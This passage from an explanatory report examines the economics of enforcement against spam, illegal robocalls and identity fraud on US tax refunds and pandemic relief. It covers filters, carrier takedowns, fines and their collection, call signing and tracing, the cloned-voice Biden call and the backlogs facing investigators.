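That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails over 26 days. The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or about $8 per million emails. Anyone paying the going rate of nearly $80 per million would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, using computers they had hijacked. The researchers had handled only about 1.5 per cent of the botnet's traffic, so they estimated that its total pharmacy sales averaged around $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At $9,500 a day, a year of continuous sending would bring in about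 $3.5 million. The researchers warned against applying these figures to other campaigns.

The campaign's profit margin was so thin that a small rise in the cost of sending, or a small fall in the number of emails that got through, could have made it unprofitable.

Spam cost everyone else far more than it earned the spammers. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, even without counting costs outside the United States. A working-paper version put the ratio for car theft at about a third of that.

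Such a lopsided ratio is awkward for courts because most of the harm consists of tiny losses to an enormous number of people, none of whom has a case worth investigating. But it also means that spammers had little money to spend on getting around measures that raised their costs. A bank impersonator who takes £3,000 from one victim has much more to spend on this.

### How filters work

Email providers filter spam in stages. They first check the address of the computer trying to connect and, if it is known for spam, refuse the connection without looking at the message. Some providers told the FTC that this step alone stopped more than 80 per cent of incoming email. Software then scores the remaining messages on their contents and routing details, and moves doubtful ones to a junk folder. Users who click "report spam" help the software recognise similar messages.

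Many providers also began to curb outgoing spam by limiting how many emails a customer could send and blocking hijacked computers from bypassing the provider's mail server. One provider told the FTC that after it took both steps, the share of spam coming from hijacked computers on its network fell almost to zero.

In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses online to attract spam and tested the filters of two free email services. One blocked 86 per cent of the spam and the other 95 per cent. Three years later, Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, about 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about 131 in 100,000. All four filters kept out nearly all the emails, but the results cover one campaign over a few weeks,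 so they don't rank the services.

Filters did not reduce the amount of spam sent, and may have increased it. Kanich and colleagues describe spammers responding to better filters by sending more messages and varying the wording of each one.

Filters also cost money and make mistakes. American businesses' spending on anti-spam products reportedly rose from $300 million in 2003 to nearly $1 billion in 2004. Lyris, an email marketing firm, put the rate of wrongly filtered messages at American providers at 3.3 per cent in early 2005 and 1.4 per cent a few months later. Providers still had good reason to pay for filters, because spam clogged their servers and annoyed their customers. They could also block spam without a suspect, evidence or a judge's time.

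### Disconnecting McColo

A more drastic approach was to cut off the computers that controlled the botnets. McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included the operators of several large botnets. In November 2008, after inquiries from the journalist Brian Krebs, two of the carriers that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. They did so without a court order, and no prosecutor had charged anyone. Worldwide spam fell within hours, by estimates ranging from about half to three-quarters.

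By the following spring, volume was back to roughly its old level. Volume may also have recovered after other takedowns with dramatic initial results, such as one in 2009 that cut global email traffic by a third, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012).

Prices on the underground market help explain the recovery. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories* that access to a thousand hijacked computers cost about $200 if they were in Western countries and $5 to $10 if they were in Asia. A new web domain could cost less than a dollar. Losing a host therefore interrupted the business for a while, but the operators could replace it cheaply. The two carriers' decisions were still worthwhile, because they led to several months with far less spam.

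### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, traced the sites behind them and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. For 76 of those orders, they identified the bank that received the money for the seller.

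The study found only 13 banks handling payments for spam-advertised goods. Three of them handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods in the study, and one in Azerbaijan handled more than 60 per cent. The sellers needed Visa or Mastercard to reach Western customers, and few banks would knowingly take such risky business. The researchers could not find anyone willing to supply a new account in less than five days, whereas a domain can be replaced in minutes. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks on a regularly updated list.

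Card networks and brand owners soon tried a related approach. An investigator placed a test order, the card network identified the seller's bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales programmes over two years. Accounts that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers compared what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme with what happened after accounts disappeared without a known complaint.

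| Next attempt to buy | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No known complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints pushed sellers out of their banks. Moving was expensive because banks held back part of a risky seller's revenue as security, and a seller who left in a hurry could forfeit more than $1 million. But most sellers found another bank, and complaints barely changed the overall share of sellers who stopped selling.

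The results differed by product. Among pirated-software sellers, no further purchase succeeded through 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without, so accounts that drew complaints were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop. The samples are small, but other evidence also suggests that complaints worked against software sellers. One large software company had complained about every programme that sold pirated copies, and kept complaining whenever a seller opened a new account. In late November 2011, a member of an underground forum reported that all the software programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that several of them used collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, which probably contributed to the closures.

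Complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and pharmacies made more money, though one of their advertisers still complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Sellers also began to screen out investigators. Over the two years, 14 pharmacy programmes insisted on phoning the buyer before processing some orders. Complaints worked best when they were persistent enough to get a seller's new bank account closed as quickly as the last.

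It also works only against sellers who take card payments. Phishers are after passwords and don't need a merchant account. In 2005, the FTC was already worried that harmful messages were replacing advertisements. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005. CAN-SPAM did not cover phishing, although the FTC and prosecutors could pursue it under other laws.

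### Spam in 2025 and 2026

The security company Kaspersky classed a little under half of the world's email as spam in 2025. Most users see little of it, and Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. In 2005, the FTC put its greatest hopes in authentication, which lets a mail server check that a message really comes from the domain it names. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use it in February 2024. Authentication stops fraudsters from using a bank's exact domain, but they can authenticate a similar-looking domain of their own.

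Barracuda, a company that sells email filters, estimated that AI had generated 51 per cent of the spam it detected in April 2025. Its filters caught these messages, so they evidently stop some AI-written spam, but the figure doesn't measure how much gets past them.

Varied wording is also an old problem. Storm built each message from templates and word lists so that no two were identical, and filters coped partly by checking the sender. A single public blacklist included 81 per cent of the Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries. Of the machines added to it after they received their instructions, half were listed within an hour and a half.

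Small, targeted campaigns are a greater threat to filters than new wording. At Storm's rate, 100 sales would take about 1.2 billion emails, and sending on that scale is easy to notice. At the click and conversion rates that Heiding and colleagues used for AI-written phishing, 100 successful frauds would take about 2,300 to 31,000 emails. Real recipients would probably be warier than the study's volunteers, but even a hundred times as many emails would be less than 1% of Storm's total. A gang could spread them over many accounts and weeks, leaving much less evidence for blacklisting the senders.

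### Why email was easier to filter

Filters greatly reduced the spam people saw without adding to the courts' caseload, but the senders remained free to try again or move to another channel.

They also benefited from the way email works, because the provider has the whole message before the recipient sees it and can compare it with millions of others. If the software can't classify a message confidently, it can put it in the junk folder, where the recipient can still find it if it was put there by mistake.

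A phone call has no content to check until someone answers, so a carrier that wants to block it before then must rely on the number and the pattern of calls. A bank has a different problem when a deceived customer approves a payment, because the instruction comes from the real account holder. If the bank holds a legitimate payment by mistake, someone may miss the deadline for buying a house.

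## Robocalls: large fines, little collected, and a turn to telephone carriers

A robocall is a phone call that a computer dials and that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Schools use robocalls to announce closures, and pharmacies use them for prescription reminders. Fraudsters use them to find the few people who will talk to a fake tax inspector. YouMail, a company that makes call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received about 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, including both legal and illegal calls. Regulators have fined illegal callers for years and collected little of the money, so they have increasingly turned to the telephone companies that carry the calls.

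### How calls became cheap

Fifty years ago, a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and carriers rounded up to the next minute. Most illegal robocalls now start with companies that carry calls over the internet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, put the wholesale price of calling a US mobile from almost anywhere in the world at under a cent a minute. Carriers also began to bill in six-second steps, which, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), made short calls much cheaper and created a niche for providers that specialise in them.

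A robocall costs less than a tenth of a cent if the recipient hangs up within six seconds, so a million such calls cost less than $1,000. At 25 cents a minute, with each call billed as a full minute, they would have cost $250,000.

Starting a telephone company also became cheap. A small internet provider can rent servers, sign up customers online and operate from a virtual office with hardly any staff. The industry group that traces illegal calls found 270 new providers in 2023 and 275 more in 2024.

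Callers can also choose which number appears on the recipient's screen, a practice called spoofing. A doctor may legitimately use it to show the surgery's number when calling from a personal phone, but a fraudster can show a bank's number or a local one, which makes people more likely to answer and points investigators towards someone who had nothing to do with the call.

### What the law forbids

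The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 bans most calls that use an artificial or recorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The National Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has run since 2003, lets people opt out of sales calls, including those from human callers. It held more than 258 million numbers in 2025, but fraudsters ignore it, so it mainly restrains companies that want to obey the law. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans spoofing meant to defraud or cause harm.

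Congress strengthened these laws in 2019 with the TRACED Act. The Act let the FCC propose a fine against an illegal robocaller without first issuing a warning, and gave it four years instead of one to act against intentional violations. It also raised some penalties and required carriers to verify caller ID.

The 1991 Act also lets recipients sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In principle, this adds enforcement without using agency staff. But lawyers who work for a share of the winnings need a defendant who can pay, usually an established company. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* (2025), a US Chamber of Commerce representative complained that one law firm had brought more than 155 such cases in three years. He speaks for the businesses that face these suits, some of which may well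 deserve to lose, but his complaint fits the lawyers' incentives. Private suits are also unlikely to reach an anonymous caller abroad.

### From notice to collection

To fine a robocaller, the FCC first investigates and issues a Notice of Apparent Liability, which sets out the alleged violations and proposes an amount. The target can respond or negotiate. If the commissioners still want a penalty, they vote on a forfeiture order, which imposes it. If the caller doesn't pay, the FCC cannot go to court to collect. It has to refer the case to the Justice Department, whose lawyers decide whether to sue.

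The FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). In the other cases, the department may have been unable to find the caller or had more urgent work. In one case it pursued, against a man in Idaho, the FCC made the referral in March 2021 and a court ordered a $9.9 million penalty three years later. The Congressional Research Service describes that money as recovered, but the Justice Department announced only the court's order. The FCC reported that neither it nor the Justice Department collected any penalties for robocall violations in 2024.

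The FTC, by contrast, asks a federal court for the penalty, either directly or through the Justice Department. A court order therefore already exists by the time anyone owes money, though the agency still has to find the money. In one case, the FTC announced that a judge had ordered a telemarketing company and its owners to pay $28.7 million for millions of calls to numbers on the registry.

In 2019, the Wall Street Journal compared the two agencies' records in an article that Fox News republished in part. The table adds more recent figures from the agencies' reports to Congress.

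| Agency and period | Imposed or sought | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2015 to early 2019 | $208.4 million | $6,790 | 0.003% |
| FCC, 2024 | $6 million | nothing | 0% |
| FTC, 2004 to early 2019 | $1.5 billion | $121 million | 8% |
| FTC, 2003 to 2025 | no total given | nearly $400 million | unknown |

Secondary reports sometimes mix up the FTC and the FCC. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* attributed the FTC's $1.5 billion to the FCC and described the FTC as the body that collects it. This makes the FCC's collection rate look more than 2,000 times higher than it was.

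The FTC's higher collection rate doesn't prove that it works harder, because the two agencies' totals differ. The FTC's includes money for victims as well as penalties, and it covers more years, so slow payers have had longer to pay. The FCC's includes recent orders that the Justice Department had little time to enforce. Still, these differences seem too small to explain a gap between 8 per cent and almost nothing.

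The $1.5 billion also includes money that the FTC may never have expected to receive, because settlements often suspend part of the announced sum. In a 2025 case over tens of millions of calls, the FTC obtained a $2 million penalty but agreed to suspend half if the company paid on time, according to Orrick's *FTC obtains $1M penalty for alleged illegal telemarketing calls* (2025). In 2024, a company that had helped deliver billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty, all of which the government suspended because the company couldn't pay.

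The FTC has brought few cases in recent years. Its *Enforcement of the Do Not Call Registry* listed 151 actions by late 2020, and the agency has since put the total at 173 lawsuits. If both figures count the same kind of case, the FTC has added about four a year, while it received more than 2.6 million complaints in fiscal year 2025.

### Why callers cannot pay

Many robocallers are individuals or tiny companies that can make millions of calls without owning much, because they rent nearly everything they need. Penalties can grow with the number of calls while the caller's assets stay small, so the largest fines may be the least likely to bring in any money. Some offenders close one company and open another, and some live abroad, where an American judgment is hard to enforce.

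This limits the saving Becker saw in punishing a few people harshly. A caller with $20,000 has little more to fear from a $200 million fine than from a $2 million one, so the TRACED Act's higher penalties do little to deter him. Prison would deter him more, but the FCC can't bring criminal charges.

A Senate bill from the previous Congress would have let the FCC sue for unpaid fines if the Justice Department didn't act in time. The Congressional Research Service points out that the FCC might then need more lawyers. Those lawyers could pursue cases the Justice Department considers too small, but they couldn't collect from defendants who have no money.

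### Signing calls

Carriers are easier to find than callers, and every call has to pass through one. The FCC therefore requires carriers to vouch for the calls they carry, using a system called STIR/SHAKEN.

When a customer makes a call, the originating carrier attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. The top grade, often called A-level, means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number shown. The middle grade means the carrier knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. The lowest is for calls the carrier cannot vouch for, such as those arriving from abroad. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and uses the grade, along with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

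The largest carriers had to adopt the system by June 2021, and nearly all others by the end of 2023. In early 2026, however, only about 45 per cent of call traffic was fully signed. Some smaller carriers still use older equipment that can't carry the signature, and international calls cause further problems.

The signature also contains no information about what the caller says. A fraudster who rents a genuine number can get the top grade. Josh Bercu, who runs the industry's tracing group, told the House hearing that high-volume illegal telemarketers had responded to the system by switching from spoofed numbers to real ones.

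Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator at AT&T and T-Mobile, found evidence that robocallers rent numbers in 1.77 million complaints made to the FTC between October 2024 and July 2025. In 74 per cent of them, the caller's number belonged to one of 23 providers, which together controlled about 19 per cent of assigned number ranges. If callers were making up numbers at random, those providers' share of complaints should have been close to 19 per cent. Some callers may deliberately spoof numbers from those ranges, but renting them is a simpler explanation. *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, a fiercely critical article in the trade publication Commsrisk, quotes the analysis from Walker's submission to the FCC.

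### Tracing calls back

A call may pass through several carriers, each of which knows only the company that handed it the call. To trace a call, investigators once had to send a separate subpoena to every carrier in the chain. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of telephone companies that the FCC has designated for this work, now traces calls through an online portal.

The group first asks the recipient's carrier which company delivered the suspicious call, then asks that company the same question. It continues until it reaches the carrier where the call began or a company fails to answer. Since January 2024, carriers have had to reply within 24 hours. The originating carrier must investigate its customer, and the group can pass the evidence to the FCC, the FTC or state attorneys general.

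Carriers can trace a call within hours. They did so when someone phoned a threat to a high school in West Virginia, and helped police establish that the call had not come from the local area.

The group began 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. That is few compared with the roughly 52 billion robocalls Americans received that year, but one trace can expose a campaign of millions of calls. Bercu credits tracing and joint work with the FCC and the states with nearly eliminating car-warranty calls, once the country's most common robocall campaign.

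But finding the carrier doesn't ensure that anyone acts. In 2024, 69 per cent of completed traces led the originating carrier to warn or disconnect the caller, down from 84 per cent the year before. A warning may be just an email. Bercu also said that foreign operators had started setting up American companies that probably have no staff in the country, so a trace can lead to a US address where there is nobody to question.

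### Removing a carrier from the network

Besides fining a carrier, the FCC can effectively put it out of business without suing it or finding any assets. Carriers must file a public description of how they prevent illegal calls in a register called the Robocall Mitigation Database. If the FCC removes a carrier from the register, other carriers must refuse its calls.

The FCC can also remove carriers in bulk. In December 2024, it told 2,411 providers to correct their entries or explain why they should keep them. In August 2025, it removed 185 providers that had turned up in traces, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. No court could have handled that many companies so quickly. But some of the removed companies may have been dormant or careless, so the total doesn't show how many illegal calls the removals stopped.

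Removing the worst offenders from the register still depends on someone noticing them. Walker identified 49 providers that had each received more than five tracing requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and had reportedly ignored at least 85 per cent of them. The FCC removed 31 of these providers, after an average of two years, and the other 18 were still registered when he wrote. Another company, Chase Tech, had submitted a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its plan for preventing robocalls. It stayed on the register for nine months after tracing reports first listed it as unresponsive. The delay suggests that nobody had read the plan, since a reader would have spotted the problem in seconds. The FCC has since approved a filing fee, annual recertification and a portal for reporting bad entries.

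The FCC has a separate procedure for blocking a carrier over particular calls. It first sends the company a notice to investigate. If the company doesn't respond properly, the FCC issues a preliminary order giving it a last chance, then a final order requiring neighbouring carriers to stop accepting its traffic 30 days later. Veriwave Telco received a notice about fake tax-relief calls in April 2024 and never replied. The FCC issued the preliminary order three months later.

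Fines are still useful, particularly against gateway providers, the first American carriers to accept calls from abroad. In April 2026, the FCC proposed a $4.5 million penalty against one of them, Voxbeam. A gateway provider is within reach of American law even if its customers aren't, and it needs the goodwill of other carriers to stay in business. But a small carrier may have as little money to pay a fine as the callers it serves.

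Bills in both houses of Congress would deal with this by having carriers put up money in advance. The Senate version requires a $100,000 bond before a carrier can transmit calls in the United States, while the House version lets the FCC set a bond of up to that amount. The company issuing the bond would have reason to check the carrier carefully. The cost would fall hardest on honest small carriers, some of which also need money to replace equipment that can't handle signatures.

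### The New Hampshire call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and encouraged them not to vote in the primary.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted organising the calls. He wrote the script, hired an acquaintance to clone the voice and had another company pass the calls to the carrier Lingo Telecom, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. He paid $150 for the cloned voice. He also chose the number voters would see, which belonged to a prominent local political operative who had nothing to do with the scheme.

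Lingo gave the calls the top grade, vouching for a number that did not belong to its customer. The signature system therefore made the spoofed calls look more trustworthy. But investigators soon traced them to Lingo, and the FCC sent the company a notice on 6 February, 16 days after voters received the calls.

That month, the FCC also ruled that the 1991 Act's limits on artificial voices cover voices generated by AI. Callers who use them need the recipient's consent, as they do for recordings, and individuals and state attorneys general can sue callers who don't get it. Kramer's message was prerecorded, so the old wording arguably covered it already, and the ruling matters more for software that talks to people live. Using a cloned-voice call to steal money is illegal in any case, but the Congressional Research Service thinks such a call to a single relative would count as a robocall only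 if the caller also used an automatic dialler. The FCC, however, describes the Act as covering calls that use either an artificial voice or an automatic dialler.

In May 2024, the FCC proposed fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo, and Kramer faced more than two dozen criminal charges (Fortune, 2024). Lingo settled in August for $1 million and promised to check its customers' information more thoroughly (WBUR, 2024). The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed the full $6 million on Kramer in September, with one commissioner dissenting. The legal basis was the false caller ID, so calls using a human impersonator instead of AI could have led to the same fine. Kramer didn't pay, and in December the FCC referred the case to the Justice Department.

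In June 2025, a jury in Belknap County, New Hampshire, acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer had already admitted arranging the calls, so more work to identify the caller could hardly have changed the verdict.

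The League of Women Voters also sued Kramer in federal court. He never appeared, and five months after his acquittal the judge entered a default judgment ordering him to pay three voters a total of $22,500. According to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he said he would not pay that or the FCC's fine.

A $150 recording led to two FCC penalty cases, a referral to the Justice Department, a jury trial and a federal lawsuit. Only the carrier agreed to pay anything. Authorities had advantages they lack in most frauds, including a suspect who lived in the United States and admitted what he had done. Kramer's fine was the only one the FCC both proposed and imposed under the main robocall provisions in 2024.

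Publicity from the case may have discouraged other political consultants, who have reputations and careers to protect. It would probably do less to deter a fraud gang abroad, which would mainly notice how long the process takes.

### Fewer complaints, almost as many calls

YouMail estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.5 billion in 2025, a drop of about 10 per cent. In July 2026 they received 4.35 billion, close to the monthly average for 2025. These totals include legal calls, so illegal calls may have fallen more. Bercu told Congress that scam robocalls had dropped by about half.

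Complaints have also fallen much further than calls. The FTC received about five million reports of unwanted calls in fiscal year 2021 and 48 per cent fewer in 2025, although the total rose from 2024 to 2025. The FCC's figures show what people complained about.

| Subject of complaints to the FCC | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry | 92,043 | 57,917 | 73,028 |
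| Recorded or automatically dialled calls and junk faxes | 38,657 | 31,042 | 33,137 |
| False caller ID | 53,763 | 31,594 | 29,180 |

A single complaint can appear in more than one row. Complaints about false caller ID fell the most over the four years, by 46 per cent, and kept falling in 2024 while those in the other two rows rose. This pattern is consistent with call signing making spoofing harder and callers switching to real numbers. But people may also have become worse at recognising spoofed calls, and so reported fewer of them.

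Criminal enforcement has sometimes cut robocalls sharply. Bercu said that calls impersonating the US tax authority fell by 80 per cent overnight after Indian police, working with the FBI, raided call centres in India. Such raids need co-operation between governments, but arresting the staff of a few call centres can stop calls to millions of people. Civil fines are a less convincing explanation for falls in call volume, since callers so rarely pay them. Volume often falls after a big case or a new technical measure, then recovers as callers adapt.

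Blocking probably explains more of the drop in complaints. People rarely complain about calls they never hear, even if the caller keeps dialling. Wireless carriers told Congress that they block or label more than 45 billion scam calls a year, a figure from their trade association. It cannot simply be subtracted from YouMail's total, because a labelled call may still ring. Many people also ignore unknown numbers now, which reduces complaints but means they miss some calls from hospitals and schools.

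According to Bercu, some fraudsters have also moved from mass robocalls to targeted scams in which they know exactly whom they are phoning. His group traced 1,408 live calls in 2024, up from 607 in 2023, though it chooses which calls to trace and was deliberately looking at more live ones. Like small email campaigns, a few hundred well-researched calls may never trigger a filter that looks for unusual volume, and they hardly affect YouMail's estimates. AI makes such calls cheaper, so losses could rise even as robocalls decline.

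Others have moved to text messages. The call-blocking company Robokiller estimated that Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023, the last month in its figures. Reported losses to imposter scams exceeded $3.5 billion in 2025, and these scams most often began with automated texts. The losses cover every method of contact, but they suggest that complaints about calls fell at least partly because scammers switched to texts.

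The protections for texts are also weaker. Carriers filter texts, and the wireless industry says it blocked 55 billion in 2024. But there is no signature system for texts and no register from which the FCC can remove a company that sends them. The FCC's blocking rules don't cover services such as WhatsApp and iMessage.

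## Identity fraud against US tax refunds and pandemic relief

Identity fraud means using another person's details, or invented ones, to obtain money or services. The offender only has to submit a form that will be accepted, so identity fraud is not limited, as phone scams are, by the need to persuade people. With a stolen Social Security number, which identifies an American to the tax and benefits authorities, an offender can claim public money, and with a list of stolen numbers can file thousands of claims. Offenders used such lists to defraud the US government in two large surges, first for tax refunds from about 2010 and then for pandemic relief from 2020, and did not need chatbots or cloned voices to do so.

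### Filing before the victim does

American employers deduct tax from wages during the year, and workers who have overpaid get the difference back after filing a tax return, usually between January and April. CBS News' *IRS is creating unconscionable delays for a major issue, watchdog says* describes a fraud in which a thief files a return under the victim's Social Security number to claim a refund. The thief makes up a wage and an amount of tax withheld, then has the money sent to a prepaid card or an account he controls. The victim often finds out when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rejects the real return because it already has one under that number.

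The fraud worked because the IRS paid many refunds before it had employers' wage figures to check them against. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration estimated in 2012 that the IRS had missed about 1.5 million suspicious returns for the 2010 tax year, with refunds of $5.2 billion. More than 2,000 of them gave the same address in Lansing, Michigan.

The IRS first responded with more criminal cases. It opened 276 identity-theft investigations in fiscal year 2011 and 1,492 in fiscal year 2013, when prosecutors brought about 1,050 indictments. That was still roughly one indictment for every 1,400 of the returns the IRS had missed for 2010. One defendant might have filed hundreds of returns, so the ratio overstates the number of offenders who escaped indictment.

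In 2015 the IRS, state tax agencies and the tax-software industry formed a partnership called the Security Summit. Software companies began sending the IRS details of how each return was prepared, such as the device used and the time taken, which can reveal when one person is filing for hundreds of strangers. They also made customers' accounts harder to break into. The IRS had already limited the number of refunds it would pay into one bank account. From 2017, a new law required employers to submit wage figures by the end of January and delayed refunds that included certain tax credits until mid-February, which gave the IRS time to check those returns against the wage figures.

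By the IRS's count, the fraudulent returns it confirmed and stopped fell from 1.4 million in 2015 to 649,000 in 2018. The number of taxpayers who reported being victims fell by a larger share, from 677,000 to 199,000. Victims can discover the fraud without the IRS's filters, so this suggests that fraud itself fell and that the filters weren't just catching less of it. Prosecution explains the timing less well, because new investigations had already dropped by about half between 2013 and 2015, although some people convicted earlier were still in prison.

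The improvement may not have lasted. Nearly half a million taxpayers reported identity-theft cases in 2024, according to the Daily Herald's *IRS must ramp up resources for identity-theft victims, says watchdog*. If the IRS counted the same thing in 2018 and 2024, reports more than doubled between those years.

### Twenty months for a refund

Fraud filters also create work. According to MyChesCo's *National Taxpayer Advocate Reports IRS Progress, Warns of Challenges Ahead*, the IRS flagged about 2.1 million returns in the 2025 filing season and made the taxpayers prove their identity before paying their refunds. Those cases typically take several months. Confirmed victims of identity theft go to a separate unit and wait far longer.

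The figures in the table come from Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who runs the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent watchdog inside the IRS. CBS News reported her figures for 2024, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) those for 2025, and The Center Square those for 2026.

| Date | Victims' cases waiting | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 500,000 | more than 22 months |
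| End of the 2025 filing season | about 387,000 | about 20 months |
| End of the 2026 filing season | more than 500,000 | nearly 20 months |

The backlog shrank by more than 100,000 cases in a year and then grew back. The average wait hardly changed, but it is a poor guide to how long someone joining the queue now will wait if the backlog keeps growing. Many of the people waiting are owed refunds. Collins has called the delays "unconscionable" and warned that they can cause particular hardship for people on low incomes.

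Identity-theft refund cases are delayed at the IRS, not by courts or prosecutors. IRS staff must work out which return is genuine, correct the account and release the money. During the 2026 filing season, staff in the victims' unit spent about 16 per cent of their hours on identity-theft cases and about 82 per cent on telephone assistance, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Moving half of the phone time to casework would have more than tripled the hours spent on cases.

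Collins recommended in 2023 that the unit do only casework until the average wait fell below 90 days, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) repeated the recommendation in January, but the IRS has not adopted it. At a steady rate of new cases, Little's law implies that the backlog would have to fall to about 75,000 for a three-month wait, so the unit would have to clear more than 400,000 cases in addition to the new ones. Meanwhile, more calls would go unanswered, and the IRS already struggles to answer its phones. The agency is short of staff, but it has also chosen to have the unit's staff answer phones as well as work on cases.

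### Two estimates for one set of loans

The pandemic surge hit several programmes at once. States paid extra unemployment benefits, including to self-employed people who had never qualified before. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which normally runs a modest lending programme, had to run two enormous ones. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks and other lenders made loans that the government guaranteed and would forgive if the business spent the money on wages and other permitted costs. Under the Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme, the SBA lent the money itself and expected repayment. To pay quickly, all these programmes relied heavily on applicants' own statements that they qualified.

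*COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, put unemployment fraud between April 2020 and May 2023 at $100 billion to $135 billion. The Small Business Administration's independent inspector general estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. Ware (2023), then the inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee that this was at least 17 per cent of the money lent and involved more than 4 million loans.

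The SBA disagreed and published its own estimate of about $36 billion. Its officials argued that 74 per cent of borrowers had made payments and that fraudsters would be unlikely to repay a loan, according to The Washington Times (2023). This argument is reasonable for the disaster loans but much weaker for the Paycheck Protection Program, because the government forgave more than nine in ten of those loans, so most borrowers had nothing to repay.

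Ware's office did not investigate 4 million borrowers individually. It started from loans that resembled known frauds and then looked for others that shared details with them. An honest business could share an address or a tax preparer with a dishonest one, so the loans the office called "potentially" fraudulent may include legitimate ones. The SBA's lower figure came from its own screening, so it may leave out fraud that the screening missed. The true amount could be far from either figure, but even $36 billion would be far more than investigators could pursue loan by loan.

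### A century of leads

Complaints to the inspector general's hotline passed 100,000 in the first year and 270,000 by November 2023. Other agencies lent ten volunteers to type some of them into the case-tracking system. Ware's analysts found more than 104,000 leads in the complaints that investigators could act on. He told senators that these represented "more than 100 years of investigative case work", but did not show the calculation.

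It can be roughly reconstructed from the office's annual figures in the Congressional Research Service's *SBA's Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* (2026). The figures cover all the office's work, including cases unrelated to the pandemic, and the staff numbers include auditors.

| Fiscal year | Staff | Cases opened | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 110 | 59 | 36 |
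| 2020 | 118 | 295 | 32 |
| 2021 | 129 | 398 | 137 |
| 2022 | 155 | 559 | 194 |
| 2023 | 177 | 195 | 216 |
| 2024 | 211 | 255 | 278 |
| 2025 | 182 | 176 | 221 |

The time needed is

years = leads ÷ (cases opened per year × leads per case)

From 2020 to 2023 the office opened an average of about 362 cases a year. If each case dealt with one lead, 104,000 leads would take about 287 years at that rate, 186 years at the 2022 peak of 559 cases, and 591 years at the 2025 rate. To finish in 100 years, the office would need to deal with 1,040 leads a year, or about three per case at the average rate. Ware may have assumed a similar ratio, which is plausible. One Los Angeles ring, for example, used dozens of fake, stolen or invented identities to submit at least 150 applications.

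Grouping connected leads into single cases therefore matters more than any likely increase in staff. If the average case covered 30 leads and took no longer than a case does now, the same office could clear the backlog in about ten years. But larger cases usually take longer, and many leads probably can't be grouped because they involve one dishonest shop owner with no accomplices.

Poor referrals were part of the problem. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (March 2025), a separate audit with the same main title, found that the SBA had sent its inspector general almost 3 million referrals about disaster loans. Around 2 million were unusable because they were duplicates, contained errors or lacked details investigators needed. The SBA had used automated screening to flag suspicious applications, with machine learning for some of the loans. Such screening produces referrals far faster than agents can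 investigate them.

### Whether more staff brought more convictions

Between 2021 and 2024, the office's staff grew by 64 per cent and its convictions doubled. In 2025, staff fell by 14 per cent and convictions fell by 21 per cent. This is consistent with the office having many solvable cases but too few staff to take them on.

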